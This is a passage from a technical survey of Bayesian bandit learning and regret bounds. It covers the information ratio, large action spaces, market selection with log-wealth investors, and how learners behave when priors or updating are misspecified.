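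H = Σₐ pₐ ln(1/pₐ).

Entropy is zero if the learner already knows the best action, and at its maximum of ln K if all K actions are equally likely to be best. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in this entropy. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained in the round).

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best action.

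The regret bound follows in a few lines. By definition, the regret in a round is the square root of Γ times the information gained. Over all rounds, the expected gains add up to at most H, since the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. For a given total, the sum of the square roots is highest when every round has the same gain, H/T. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, then

Bayes regret ≤ T × √(ΓH/T) = √(ΓHT).

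For Thompson sampling with payoffs between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is at most K/2 under bandit feedback and at most ½ under full information.

Linear bandits fall between these cases. The learner knows d features of each action, and an action's average payoff is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so a payoff from one action can provide evidence about others. Γ is at most d/2.

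The table applies these bounds to 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds. In the last column, one action has a 90% chance of being the best and the others share the remaining 10% equally, which lowers the entropy from 6.9 nats to 1.0.

| Problem | Limit on Γ | Bound if all actions are equally likely to be best | Bound if one action is 90% likely to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit feedback, unrelated actions | 500 | 5,877 | 2,254 |
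| Bandit feedback, linear payoffs with 10 features | 5 | 588 | 225 |
| Full information | 0.5 | 186 | 71 |

Entropy only partly replaces the number of actions, because K still appears in Γ when the actions are unrelated. In this example, structure also lowers the bound more than the prior does. Going from unrelated actions to ten features divides the bound by ten, while the informative prior divides it by 2.6.

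The bound always grows like √T, even when regret stops growing. In the coin game with full information, the bound is 59 after 10,000 rounds, while Thompson sampling's regret never exceeds about 3.4.

### Why structure matters more than the count

Suppose a funder chooses 5 of 20 projects in each round and earns the average of their results. There are 15,504 possible choices, so the entropy is at most 9.65 nats. If the funder sees the result of each chosen project, and the projects are independent given the evidence so far, Russo and Van Roy's limit on Γ is

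d/(2m²) = 20/(2 × 5²) = 0.4,

where d is the number of projects and m the number it can choose. Over 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling's Bayes regret is then at most 196. If the funder saw only the average, the linear bound would apply and give 982. If it treated every choice as an unrelated arm, the bound would be 27,350, more than the 10,000 it could possibly lose.

Thompson sampling plays only actions that are best under some model in the prior, so we can leave all other actions out of K. With M models and one best action under each, K is at most M, even if the learner has a million actions to choose from.

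When actions form a continuum, such as all prices in a range, the entropy of the best action can be infinite. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, avoid this problem by grouping cases that lead to nearly the same payoff. Their bound for linear bandits is of order d√(T log T), regardless of the number of actions. Their proof still requires finite sets of actions or models. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*.

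The bound of Gouverneur and colleagues uses the covering number N(ε), the smallest number of actions such that every action lies within a distance ε of one of them. For linear bandits with payoffs between −1 and 1, it is

Bayes regret ≤ √(2dT ln N(ε)) + εT.

The second term accounts for the regret from ignoring differences within groups. Suppose there are ten features and the actions fill a ball of radius 1. With ε = 0.01, about 10²³ groups are enough, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 53. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 42,600, or 0.043 per round.

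A learner can benefit from structure without a correct prior. In *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023), Xu and Zeevi describe an algorithm that constructs a new worst-case belief in every round, updates it by Bayes' rule and draws its next action from the result. Even against an adversary, its regret is at most of order √(KT ln K) for K unrelated arms and d√T for linear bandits. But without a prior, the bound contains ln K instead of the entropy, so the learner loses the benefit of knowing that some actions are more likely to be best.

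### Choosing a representative subset

Another approach discards most of the actions before learning starts. In *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025), Zhou and Mannor give the example of a pharmacy that cannot stock every drug. Each patient is a new bandit problem with the same list of possible treatments. Drugs with similar ingredients tend to have similar effects, so a small stock may contain something nearly optimal for almost everyone.

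Zhou, Kozdoba and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families*, propose a simple algorithm for choosing a subset of actions. It repeatedly draws a bandit problem at random, finds that problem's best action and adds it to the subset. It does not require information about which actions are similar.

Choosing the actions with the highest average payoffs can work badly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, there are two equally common types of problem and three actions:

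| Action | Payoff in type 1 | Payoff in type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |

A and B have the highest averages, but a learner limited to them can earn only 0.55 on average, even if it always picks the better one. With A and C, it can earn 1. The sampling algorithm selects A and C, because B is never the best action.

Sampling is likely to miss a group of similar actions only if that group rarely contains the best action. If a group contains the best action in 20% of problems, ten draws miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it contains the best action in only 1% of problems, ten draws miss it about 90% of the time, but missing it causes a loss only in that 1% of problems. An evenly spaced grid would cover every region regardless of its importance, but Zhou and Mannor point out that the number of points it needs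 grows like (1/ε)ⁿ in n dimensions, which is ten billion for ε = 0.1 and n = 10.

If the learner keeps k actions and then uses Thompson sampling, Zhou and colleagues bound its regret against the full set by

Bayes regret ≤ C√(kT ln T) + T × (average loss per round from the restriction),

where C is a constant. The second term is linear in T, so a restricted learner is not a no-regret learner unless the subset always contains the best action. The advantage is faster learning at the start. Suppose C is 1 and cutting 500 actions to ten loses 0.1 per round. The restricted learner then has the lower bound for about the first 480,000 rounds.

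Zhou and colleagues also tested reducing 500 actions to ten in problems where payoffs varied smoothly from one action to the next. On new problems of 500 rounds, Thompson sampling on the ten actions had lower regret and ran faster than two methods that used all 500. One relied on the distances between actions, and the other on a prior learned from earlier problems.

The test favoured a small subset because the learners had only as many rounds as actions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that learning speed may improve less in linear bandits with few known features, where regret depends at most logarithmically on the number of actions. Even there, a smaller set can reduce the computation needed to choose each action.

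## What the difference does to long-run performance

The difference between constant and logarithmic regret matters much more when payoffs multiply than when they add. A gambler who wins 138 fewer bets out of a million has lost almost nothing, but an investor whose log wealth falls 138 nats behind a rival's has only about 10^-60 of the rival's wealth.

### Payoffs that add up

In the coin game, a player who knows that the coin favours heads wins about 600,000 of a million bets. The table shows how far four learners fall short of that total. The figures for kl-UCB and UCB1 come from their long-run formulas.

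| Learner in the coin game | Regret after a million rounds | Share of the informed player's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, even prior | 2.5 | 0.0004% |
| kl-UCB | 34 | 0.006% |
| Bayesian, prior odds of one to a trillion on the true coin | 71 | 0.012% |
| UCB1 | 138 | 0.023% |

All of these losses are tiny, and as shares of total winnings they shrink towards zero as the game goes on.

In the third row, constant regret is higher than logarithmic regret for any practical length of time. This Bayesian sees every outcome, but it starts out almost certain that the coin favours tails. Each toss changes its odds by only a factor of 1.5, so it keeps betting on tails until heads are ahead by 69. It makes 355 wrong bets on average over an infinite run, for a total regret of 71. The long-run formula for kl-UCB gives the same regret only after about three trillion rounds, or 100,000 years at one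 bet per second.

Easley and colleagues mention auctions and online retail as settings where researchers often model payoffs as additive. In these settings, a slow learner can keep earning a profit in every period. But if profits determine how much the learner can spend later, early losses also reduce later earnings, as they do in investment.

### A market in which wealth compounds

In the betting market of Easley and colleagues, each bet is an Arrow security, which pays one unit of wealth if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. There is one unit of each security, and the investors' total wealth is also one.

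Write wₙ for investor n's wealth and αₙₛ for the fraction it puts into security s. The price of the security is the total amount that investors spend on it:

pₛ = Σₙ αₙₛwₙ.

If outcome s occurs, investor n's wealth becomes wₙαₙₛ/pₛ.

Suppose two investors each own half the wealth. Ann divides hers 70–30 between two securities, and Bob divides his equally. The prices are then 0.6 and 0.4. If the first outcome occurs, Ann has 0.5 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.583 of the wealth and Bob has 0.417. If the second occurs, Ann has 0.375 and Bob has 0.625. Total wealth stays the same, so one investor gains what the other loses.

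Few real assets are Arrow securities, but investors can often construct them. Suppose a bond pays 1 whatever happens and a stock pays 1 only if the second outcome occurs. Buying the bond and selling the stock short then pays 1 only if the first outcome occurs. If the bond costs 1 and the stock 0.3, this combination costs 0.7. A market is complete if investors can construct an Arrow security for every outcome.

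The investors maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, so they divide their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. An investor that bets nothing on an outcome loses everything if that outcome occurs, so Easley and colleagues require every investor to put at least a small fraction of its wealth on each one.

### From regret to wealth

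Let aₜ be the fraction that Ann put on the outcome that occurred in round t, and bₜ the fraction that Bob put on it. Prices cancel, so each round multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by aₜ/bₜ. After T rounds,

ln(Ann's wealth / Bob's wealth) = Σₜ ln aₜ − Σₜ ln bₜ + ln(starting ratio).

Now let H be the total log payoff of the best fixed division in hindsight. Ann's hindsight regret is H − Σₜ ln aₜ, and Bob's is H − Σₜ ln bₜ. Substituting these into the equation cancels H:

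ln(Ann's wealth / Bob's wealth) = Bob's regret − Ann's regret + ln(starting ratio).

This identity holds exactly after every round, for every sequence of outcomes and any two ways of investing. Measuring regret against an investor who knows the true distribution q gives the same difference, because the benchmark cancels.

Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal wealth. If Bob's regret exceeds Ann's by c ln T, he has T^(−c) times her wealth. If it exceeds hers by aT for some constant a, he has e^(−aT) times her wealth.

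| Bob's extra regret, in nats | Bob's wealth relative to Ann's, T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ½ ln T | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| ln T | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| √T | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 0.028T | about 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰ |

The last row is the expected shortfall of an investor who always bets (0.8, 0.2) when q = (0.7, 0.3), compared with one who bets q.

The coefficient of the logarithm matters as much as the growth rate. If Ann's regret is ln T and Bob's is 2 ln T, both are good no-regret learners by the usual standard, but after a million rounds Bob has a millionth of Ann's wealth.

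### Who survives

An investor survives, in the terminology of Easley and colleagues, if its share of total wealth stays above some positive level in the long run. It vanishes if its share goes to zero. Both must happen with probability one. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

- an investor vanishes if its regret exceeds some rival's by an amount that goes to infinity
- an investor survives if and only if its regret never gets more than a bounded amount ahead of any rival's.

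The proof follows from the identity. If Bob's extra regret goes to infinity, so does the ratio of Ann's wealth to his. Ann's wealth cannot exceed one, so Bob's must go to zero. Conversely, if there are N investors and no rival ever has more than C times Bob's wealth, Bob always has at least 1/(1 + (N − 1)C) of the total.

Some investors neither survive nor vanish in this sense. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) consider investors who always bet according to their own wrong models, which differ but have the same relative entropy with respect to the truth. The log of the ratio of any two of these investors' wealth is a random walk with no drift. Each investor owns nearly the whole market at some times and almost nothing at others, so prices never settle.

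A perfect Bayesian survives against every rival that cannot foresee the outcomes. Its log wealth never falls more than a constant below that of an investor who knows q, and no such rival is likely to get far ahead of this informed investor. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the informed investor's stays the same in expectation each round, because outcome s multiplies it by αₛ/qₛ and Σₛ qₛ(αₛ/qₛ) = 1. The chance that this ratio ever grows by a factor of x or more is therefore at most 1/x.

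An investor's market share can take a long time to vanish. Suppose q = (0.7, 0.3), and a Bayesian with three equally weighted models starts with the same wealth as a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all coins. By the earlier formulas, the second investor typically has about 15% of the market after 1,000 rounds and 0.6% after a million. If each round is a trading day, 1,000 rounds take about four years and a million take about 4,000 years. If each round lasts a second, a million rounds take less than 12 days.

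A surviving investor can also hold a small share of the wealth for a long time. Suppose a Bayesian gives the true model a weight of one in a million and the rest to (0.5, 0.5). It loses about 13.8 nats to the informed investor, most of it within the first few hundred rounds. After a million rounds, the investor with the uniform prior has lost only 6.3 nats, so the Bayesian has about a two-thousandth of that investor's wealth. By the theorem, the Bayesian survives and its rival vanishes, but the Bayesian takes the lead only after about 3.6 trillion rounds.

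### A Bayesian against UCB

Easley and colleagues simulated a market with one Bayesian and one UCB investor. Both used the models (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), which included the true distribution, q = (0.7, 0.3). The Bayesian drove the UCB investor out of the market.

The published guarantees for UCB are upper bounds on regret, so they do not prove that this must happen. A learner whose regret is at most of order log T might still have bounded regret. Easley and colleagues describe the actual regret of learning algorithms in their market as an open problem.

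As shown earlier, UCB1 never stops trying any arm when payoffs are bounded. Log growth is bounded here because no model gives an outcome a probability below 0.2, so UCB1 uses each wrong model θ infinitely often. It chooses the model before seeing the outcome, so each use loses D(q‖θ) on average relative to an investor who bets q. By the law of large numbers, the total loss goes to infinity. The Bayesian stays within ln 3 of the investor who bets q, so the UCB1 investor vanishes with probability one.

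How fast it vanishes is less certain. The earlier rough estimate put UCB1 about 136 nats behind the informed investor after 10,000 rounds. If that is roughly right, UCB1's wealth would be less than 10⁻⁵⁸ times the Bayesian's.

The result does not apply to every no-regret learner. With full information, follow-the-leader would survive alongside the Bayesian because its regret is bounded on these three models, and so would exponential weights with a learning rate of 1, because it makes the same bets as the Bayesian.

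### Earlier work on market selection

The idea that markets remove poor decision-makers, which economists call the market selection hypothesis, is much older than regret analysis. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses that do not maximise returns lose resources, so economists may assume that the remaining ones behave rationally. Paul Cootner argued similarly in 1964 that stock traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and move share prices closer to true values.

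In 1992, Blume and Easley used a formal model to test whether markets favour accurate forecasters. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises their result. If everyone saves by the same rule, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome eventually own everything. If nobody does this, the most accurate forecasters do not necessarily win. Sandroni then let investors choose how much to save, and found that among those who discount the future equally, the accurate forecasters prosper and the others vanish from the market.

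This definition of accuracy is so strict that an investor can learn the true probability and still not count as accurate. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) gives the example of a fair coin and an investor with a uniform prior over its probability of heads. The investor learns that the probability is one half, but always gives zero probability to the event that exactly half of all tosses land heads in the long run, which is certain to happen.

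This definition turns out to match bounded regret. In Beker's restatement, an investor's predictions eventually become accurate if and only if the following ratio has a positive, finite limit:

probability the investor gave to the outcomes so far / true probability of those outcomes.

The logarithm of this ratio is the negative of the investor's regret against someone who knows the truth. A Bayesian with a finite list of models meets the condition because the ratio never falls below λ. With a uniform prior, the ratio shrinks like 1/√T.

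Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, compared Bayesians whose priors all have the truth in their support, and found that those with fewer parameters to estimate do better in the market. A Bayesian with a smooth prior over d dimensions has regret of about (d/2) ln T. If there are three outcomes, an investor who knows the probability of the first has one dimension to learn, and an investor who doesn't has two, so the second investor's wealth relative to the first's shrinks like 1/√T. In their later survey, Blume and Easley point out that a comparison of average growth rates would miss this difference, because (ln T)/T goes to zero.

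The survey also shows that wealth can follow Bayes' rule. Suppose each investor always bets according to a single model. Prices are then the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Each round multiplies an investor's share of wealth by the probability their model gave to the outcome, divided by that outcome's price. Bayes' rule updates the weight on a model in the same way, so prices equal the forecasts of a Bayesian whose prior weights on the models are the investors' starting shares.

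### How far the result reaches

The comparison assumes that everyone saves at the same rate. An investor with logarithmic utility who discounts the next period by a factor β reinvests a fraction β of its wealth each round and consumes the rest. For investors who always bet the same model θ, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index,

ln β − D(q‖θ),

and anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. With q = (0.7, 0.3), an investor who always bets (0.8, 0.2) and has β = 0.99 has an index of −0.038. One who knows q but has β = 0.96 has an index of −0.041, so the better-informed investor vanishes.

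Very small differences in saving can outweigh the difference between constant and logarithmic regret. Over a million rounds, the investor with a uniform prior trails the three-model Bayesian by about 5 nats. Reinvesting 99.01% of wealth each round instead of 99% adds about 101 nats over the same period, so the uniform-prior investor would finish well ahead if it alone made that change.

Complete markets are also essential, because accurate investors profit by betting against mistaken ones. Blume and Easley construct an example in which traders cannot make such bets. Two traders can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, but the other believes it triples their money and therefore saves more. The well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half at the first date to 2.5% at the tenth, and continues towards zero. According to *Market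 Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Sandroni pointed out that incomplete markets still favour traders who have both correct expectations and logarithmic utility. Such traders reinvest the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect.

In complete markets where total resources stay within fixed bounds, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. When resources grow, attitudes to risk can affect survival, even if all investors are equally patient. Suppose an investor's utility from consuming c is c^δ/δ, where a lower δ means more aversion to risk. The survival index gains an extra term, δ times the growth rate of total resources. With growth of 2% per period, an investor who knows q and has δ = −1 loses to one who always bets (0.8, 0.2) and has δ = 0.5. Blume and Easley explain that δ matters because it also affects how willing an investor is to postpone consumption.

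Once a Bayesian owns nearly the whole market and has learned q, prices are close to q. At those prices every bet is fair, so a small investor's expected wealth stays the same however it bets. If its bets keep differing from q, its wealth almost certainly goes to zero, but a tiny and shrinking chance of enormous wealth keeps the average constant. Failing to survive therefore leaves the investor much worse off if it cares about the logarithm of wealth, but no worse off if it cares only about expected wealth.

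The model also assumes that investors are price-takers, who ignore the effect of their own bets on prices. The wealth-regret identity does not need this assumption, since prices cancel for any strategy. But the assumption is part of why each investor bets its beliefs. An investor that owns most of the market and accounts for its influence on prices might bet differently.

Finally, the same distribution q must generate every round, and q must be among the distributions the Bayesian considers. If no learner considers the true process, accuracy alone no longer gives a simple ranking of learning rules. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, found that a rule's survival then depends on which other learners are in the market. They identified rules that survive regardless of how the models are wrong, but these rules work by imitating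 the most successful investors, which requires information about everyone else in the market.

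## What happens when the prior or the updating is wrong

A Bayesian whose list of models leaves out the true distribution usually still becomes certain of one model on the list. Because that model is wrong, the Bayesian's regret with logarithmic payoffs grows in proportion to time.

### The nearest model on the list

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.65, and an investor considers only the probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with equal initial weights. In the long run, the log odds between two models change on average by the difference between their relative entropies per toss, so the model with the lowest relative entropy ends up with all the weight. The models 0.7 and 0.6 are both 0.05 away from the truth, but their relative entropies are 0.0058 and 0.0053 nats, so the posterior eventually settles on 0.6. The difference is so small that chance variation outweighs it for nearly 200,000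 tosses.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for any finite list with a single nearest model. The result goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which also showed that the posterior may never settle if two or more models tie for nearest. For example, suppose the coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5 with equal probability, so the learner keeps swinging from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extends Berk's result to much richer priors and gives conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

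The mixture argument still applies to the listed models, so the investor with the 0.65 coin never trails the best of them by more than ln 3. But a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the investor cannot beat the best listed model over the whole sequence. The investor trails someone who knows the coin's bias by about 50 nats after 10,000 rounds and 5,300 after a million. Easley and colleagues prove that any Bayesian in their market whose prior omits the true distribution has linear regret and vanishes against any no-regret learner.

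An equal average of 0.7 and 0.6 would be exactly right, but as in the earlier example with alternating tosses, the Bayesian does not stay at that average.

With all-or-nothing bets, a wrong prior may do no harm. Heads is the better bet under all three models, which is correct, so regret is zero. But suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.55 and the models are 0.45 and 0.8. The model nearest the truth is 0.45, so the learner ends up betting on tails forever and loses 0.1 per round.

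### How long a nearly correct prior lasts

A Bayesian with a slightly wrong model may do well for a while, because it settles quickly and loses little per round. Easley and colleagues measure the model's error ε by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a coin, this is the difference in the probability of heads. Pinsker's inequality implies that a model with error ε loses at least 2ε² nats per round.

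Suppose the Bayesian has already settled on its nearest model and loses only this minimum. A rival with a regret of f(t) after t rounds overtakes it when

2ε²t = f(t).

| Rival's regret | Overtakes if ε = 0.05 | Overtakes if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ln 3 | 220 rounds | 5,500 rounds |
| ln t | 1,500 rounds | 54,500 rounds |
| √t | 40,000 rounds | 25,000,000 rounds |

Easley and colleagues give the survival time against a rival with logarithmic regret as O(1/ε³). This bound is correct but loose, because the solution of the equation grows only like ln(1/ε)/ε². For ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ is a million, about 18 times the survival time in the table. To stay ahead of such a rival for a million rounds, the Bayesian's model must be within about 0.0026 of the truth.

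Easley and colleagues also simulated a market with q = (0.7, 0.3) for a million rounds. The Bayesian considered (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), while a UCB investor chose among (0.7, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the last 500,000 rounds, the UCB investor held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

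The Bayesian's nearest model, (0.8, 0.2), loses 0.028 nats per round. A rival with a regret of exactly ln t would have overtaken it in fewer than 200 rounds, so UCB's early losses must have been much higher than ln t. The simulation also favored UCB by including the true distribution on its list. Without the true distribution, UCB would have had linear regret too, because it only learns to choose the best model on its list. The no-regret methods that do not need the true distribution on a list are those that compete with every fixed portfolio.

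### Noise in the updating

A Bayesian can also fail with the true model on its list if it makes small errors in updating. Easley and colleagues consider a learner with two models, one of them true, that slightly misjudges how much weight to give new evidence. In each round,

new log odds = (1 + ηₜ) × evidence from this round + (1 − ηₜ) × old log odds,

where ηₜ is either +η or −η with equal probability. The errors average zero. Their Theorem 6.5 states that the learner nevertheless never converges, and has linear regret, for any η above zero.

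The errors multiply, so they do not cancel. If η is 0.1, one error in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. After 1,000 rounds, the evidence from the first toss typically has less than 1% of its proper weight. A perfect Bayesian's log odds grow without limit because it keeps all its evidence, but this learner gradually loses old evidence, so its log odds keep fluctuating and the wrong model occasionally regains substantial weight.

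The theorem does not show how steeply regret grows, but treating the log odds as changing continuously gives a rough estimate. Suppose the true model is (0.7, 0.3) and the other is (0.6, 0.4). The learner then favours the wrong model in about 3% of rounds when η = 0.1, and in fewer than one round in 10¹⁴ when η = 0.01. Regret grows linearly in both cases, but with 1% errors the slope is far too small to matter in practice.

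### When the true distribution changes

Suppose a learner considers two coins, one landing heads with probability ¾ and the other with probability ¼. The first coin generates the first 2,000 outcomes and the second generates the next 1,000. Easley and colleagues use this example, with the switch two thirds of the way through, to prove that a single shift between distributions can cause linear regret even if the learner considers both of them.

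Before the shift, the log odds in favour of the heads-coin rise by an average of ½ ln 3 (0.55 nats) per round and reach about 1,100. After the shift they fall at the same rate, so they are still about 550 at the end. The learner therefore bets three quarters of its wealth on heads throughout the last 1,000 rounds, although heads now come up only a quarter of the time. It loses 0.55 nats per round relative to an investor who knows about the shift, or about 550 in total.

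For T rounds, the total is about 0.18T. Easley and colleagues prove a weaker limit by counting only what an even bet would lose. That is

(3 ln 3 − 4 ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.131 nats per round,

or slightly more than T/23 in total. The learner needs as many rounds after the shift as before it to return to even odds, so a long record of success makes it slower to adapt.

The prior is wrong here, not Bayes' rule, because the learner assumes that one coin generates every outcome. It could instead give equal prior weight to every sequence in which the coin stays the same or changes once. Over 3,000 rounds there are 6,000 such sequences, so the mixture argument limits its regret to ln 6,000, or 8.7 nats.

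### A wrong prior over a short run

Over a short run, a learner may not have time to correct even a small error in its prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. The visitor's tastes are a random draw from some true prior, but the site uses a different one. If ε is the total variation distance between the two priors and average payoffs differ by at most B, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

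2T²εB

over T rounds, compared with Thompson sampling with the right one. The number of actions does not matter.

One factor of T comes from the chance that the two learners' histories diverge. Thompson sampling draws a single model from its posterior each round, so a small change in the posterior rarely changes its choice. Over T rounds, the chance that the histories diverge is at most 2Tε. The other factor of T comes from the loss after they diverge, which is at most BT.

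With ten rounds, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2, while the most the learner could lose is 10. At 50 rounds the bound equals the most the learner could lose, so it becomes useless. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is nearly T²ε/2, so the T² growth is unavoidable in general. Their construction needs many more actions than rounds, and the usual √(KT) bounds are useless in that case too.

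The result extends to algorithms that draw n models per round, though the bound is n times as large. It does not extend to every Bayesian algorithm. For example, a learner might always play a certain arm if its prior gives that arm any chance of being best. Changing the prior by one part in a billion could then change every choice the learner makes.

Simchowitz and colleagues note that for very long runs, it is enough for the prior to give the truth a tiny positive weight, which they call a "grain of truth".

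### Keeping every model alive

A Bayesian adapts slowly to a shift because it has already reduced the weight of the other models to almost nothing. Easley and colleagues propose a correction in which the learner adds t⁻² to every model's weight after the Bayesian update in round t, then rescales the weights to add up to one. With M models, no weight can then fall below about 1/(t² + M).

In the two-coin example, the tails-coin still has a weight of about one in four million after 2,000 rounds, so the log odds against it are 15.2 nats instead of 1,100. After the shift, these odds fall by 0.55 nats per round, and the learner returns to even odds in about 28 rounds.

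If the distribution never changes, the additions do little harm because they shrink quickly. In their proof, Easley and colleagues show that the weights of the wrong models soon stay below t^(−4/3) with high probability, and the sum of these limits over all rounds is finite. The mixture argument gives a simpler bound that holds on every sequence. Rescaling lowers the true model's weight by at most a factor of 1 + M/t², so

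shortfall against the true model ≤ ln M + Σₜ ln(1 + M/t²).

With three models the bound is 4.2 nats for any number of rounds, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary Bayesian.

After a shift in round t, the new true model starts with a weight of at least 1/(t² + M), so the learner loses at most about 2 ln t nats before it recovers. If there are n periods, each with its own distribution from the list, total regret is of order n log T (Theorem 7.2). In the two-coin example, the loss is at most 18 nats instead of about 550.

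Some no-regret algorithms also have regret of order n log T, but their regret grows even when nothing changes, while the robust Bayesian's stays constant. The robust Bayesian is protected only against shifts between listed models, so its regret can still be linear if the true model is not on the list.

### Switching to a no-regret algorithm

For a list that may not contain the truth, Easley and colleagues suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian. The investor bets as the Bayesian does, but keeps track of what the no-regret algorithm would have earned. If the Bayesian's total falls too far behind, the investor switches permanently. The threshold after t rounds is

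L √(2t ln(π²t²T/(6λ_min))),

where L is the largest possible difference between two log payoffs in one round, and λ_min is the smallest prior weight.

The difficulty is to avoid switching because of bad luck when the prior is right. To bound the chance of such a switch, suppose the true model is drawn at random from the prior. The Bayesian's forecast is then the exact probability of each outcome given the past, so no other bet has a higher expected log payoff. The no-regret algorithm's lead in log payoff is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current one.

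The lead changes by at most L per round, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance that it exceeds the threshold in round t by 6λ_min/(π²t²T). These bounds sum to at most λ_min/T over all rounds. Each listed model accounts for at least a share λ_min of the random draws, so if any one of them is true, the chance of a false switch is at most (λ_min/T)/λ_min = 1/T.

A false switch loses at most LT and has probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most L to expected regret, which stays bounded. If the prior is wrong, hindsight regret is at most the no-regret algorithm's regret plus L and the final threshold. This bound is of order √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

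The threshold is very conservative. Suppose every bet puts at least 10% of wealth on each outcome, so L is 2.3, and the investor starts with three equally weighted models. After 10,000 rounds the threshold is about 1,760 nats. In the 0.65 coin example, the investor has lost only about 50 nats by then and would not switch.

With logarithmic payoffs, a much lower threshold is enough. Under the random draw, the Bayesian knows the exact probabilities, so the earlier bound on a rival's lead over an informed investor applies. The chance that the no-regret algorithm's wealth ever grows by a factor of T/λ_min relative to the Bayesian's is at most λ_min/T, and the chance of a false switch is again at most 1/T. The threshold can then be ln(T/λ_min), or 10.3 nats in this example. If the no-regret algorithm competes with every fixed portfolio, the investor would switch after roughly 3,000 rounds.

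### The case for under-reacting

Psychologists have often found that people change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Economists usually treat this as a mistake, but it can help when no single model is true. The rule is

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × Bayesian posterior,

with α between 0 and 1. A lower α means a weaker reaction. As Bottazzi and colleagues note, this is equivalent to the Soft-Bayes algorithm described earlier.

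*Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) gives an example with a fair coin, two models in which heads have probability 0.4 and 0.7, and α = 0.2. A Bayesian settles on 0.4 and loses 0.020 nats per round. The under-reacting learner never settles. When its forecast gets close to 0.4, moving a fraction α of the way towards 0.7 would improve it, so on average the evidence moves it away from 0.4. This happens for any α below ⅔, because two thirds of the way from 0.4 to 0.7 is 0.6, which is as far from the truth as 0.4. The forecast spends most of its time between 0.4 and 0.6. A rough calculation gives a loss of about 0.004 nats per round, a fifth of the Bayesian's, so regret still grows linearly but much more slowly.

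Under-reacting costs little if the prior is right. Massari's proof implies that the learner never trails any listed model by more than

ln(1/λ_min)/α

on any sequence. With two equally weighted models and α = 0.2, this is 3.5 nats. In a market, the Bayesian can therefore never drive out an under-reacting investor with the same prior, but the reverse can happen.

A learner can also react less and less over time, for example by setting α to 1/t in round t. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) proves that the learner's forecast then converges to the best average of its models. In one of the paper's examples, three outcomes are equally likely, and each of three models gives a different outcome a probability of 0.2 and the other two 0.4. A Bayesian loses about 0.05 nats per round, however long it learns. The under-reacting learner's forecast converges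 to the equal average of the three models, which matches the true probabilities.

The effect of under-reacting depends on how the learner does it. A learner could instead raise each model's probability for the observed outcome to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule. This shrinks every change in the log odds by the same factor, so the learner still settles on the nearest single model, but more slowly.

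Convergence can also be too slow to help. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3), the two models are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), and α is 1/t. After a million rounds, the learner typically still gives the wrong model a weight of about 40% and has lost roughly 4,000 nats, while a Bayesian loses at most ln 2 nats. With a constant α, the learner no longer converges to the best average, but its regret stays bounded when a listed model is true.

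The prior could instead include every average of the models. Massari objects that this slows learning if one of the original models is true, because regret under a prior over a continuum grows logarithmically with time. He adds that a Bayesian who is certain that one of the original models is true has no reason to add more.

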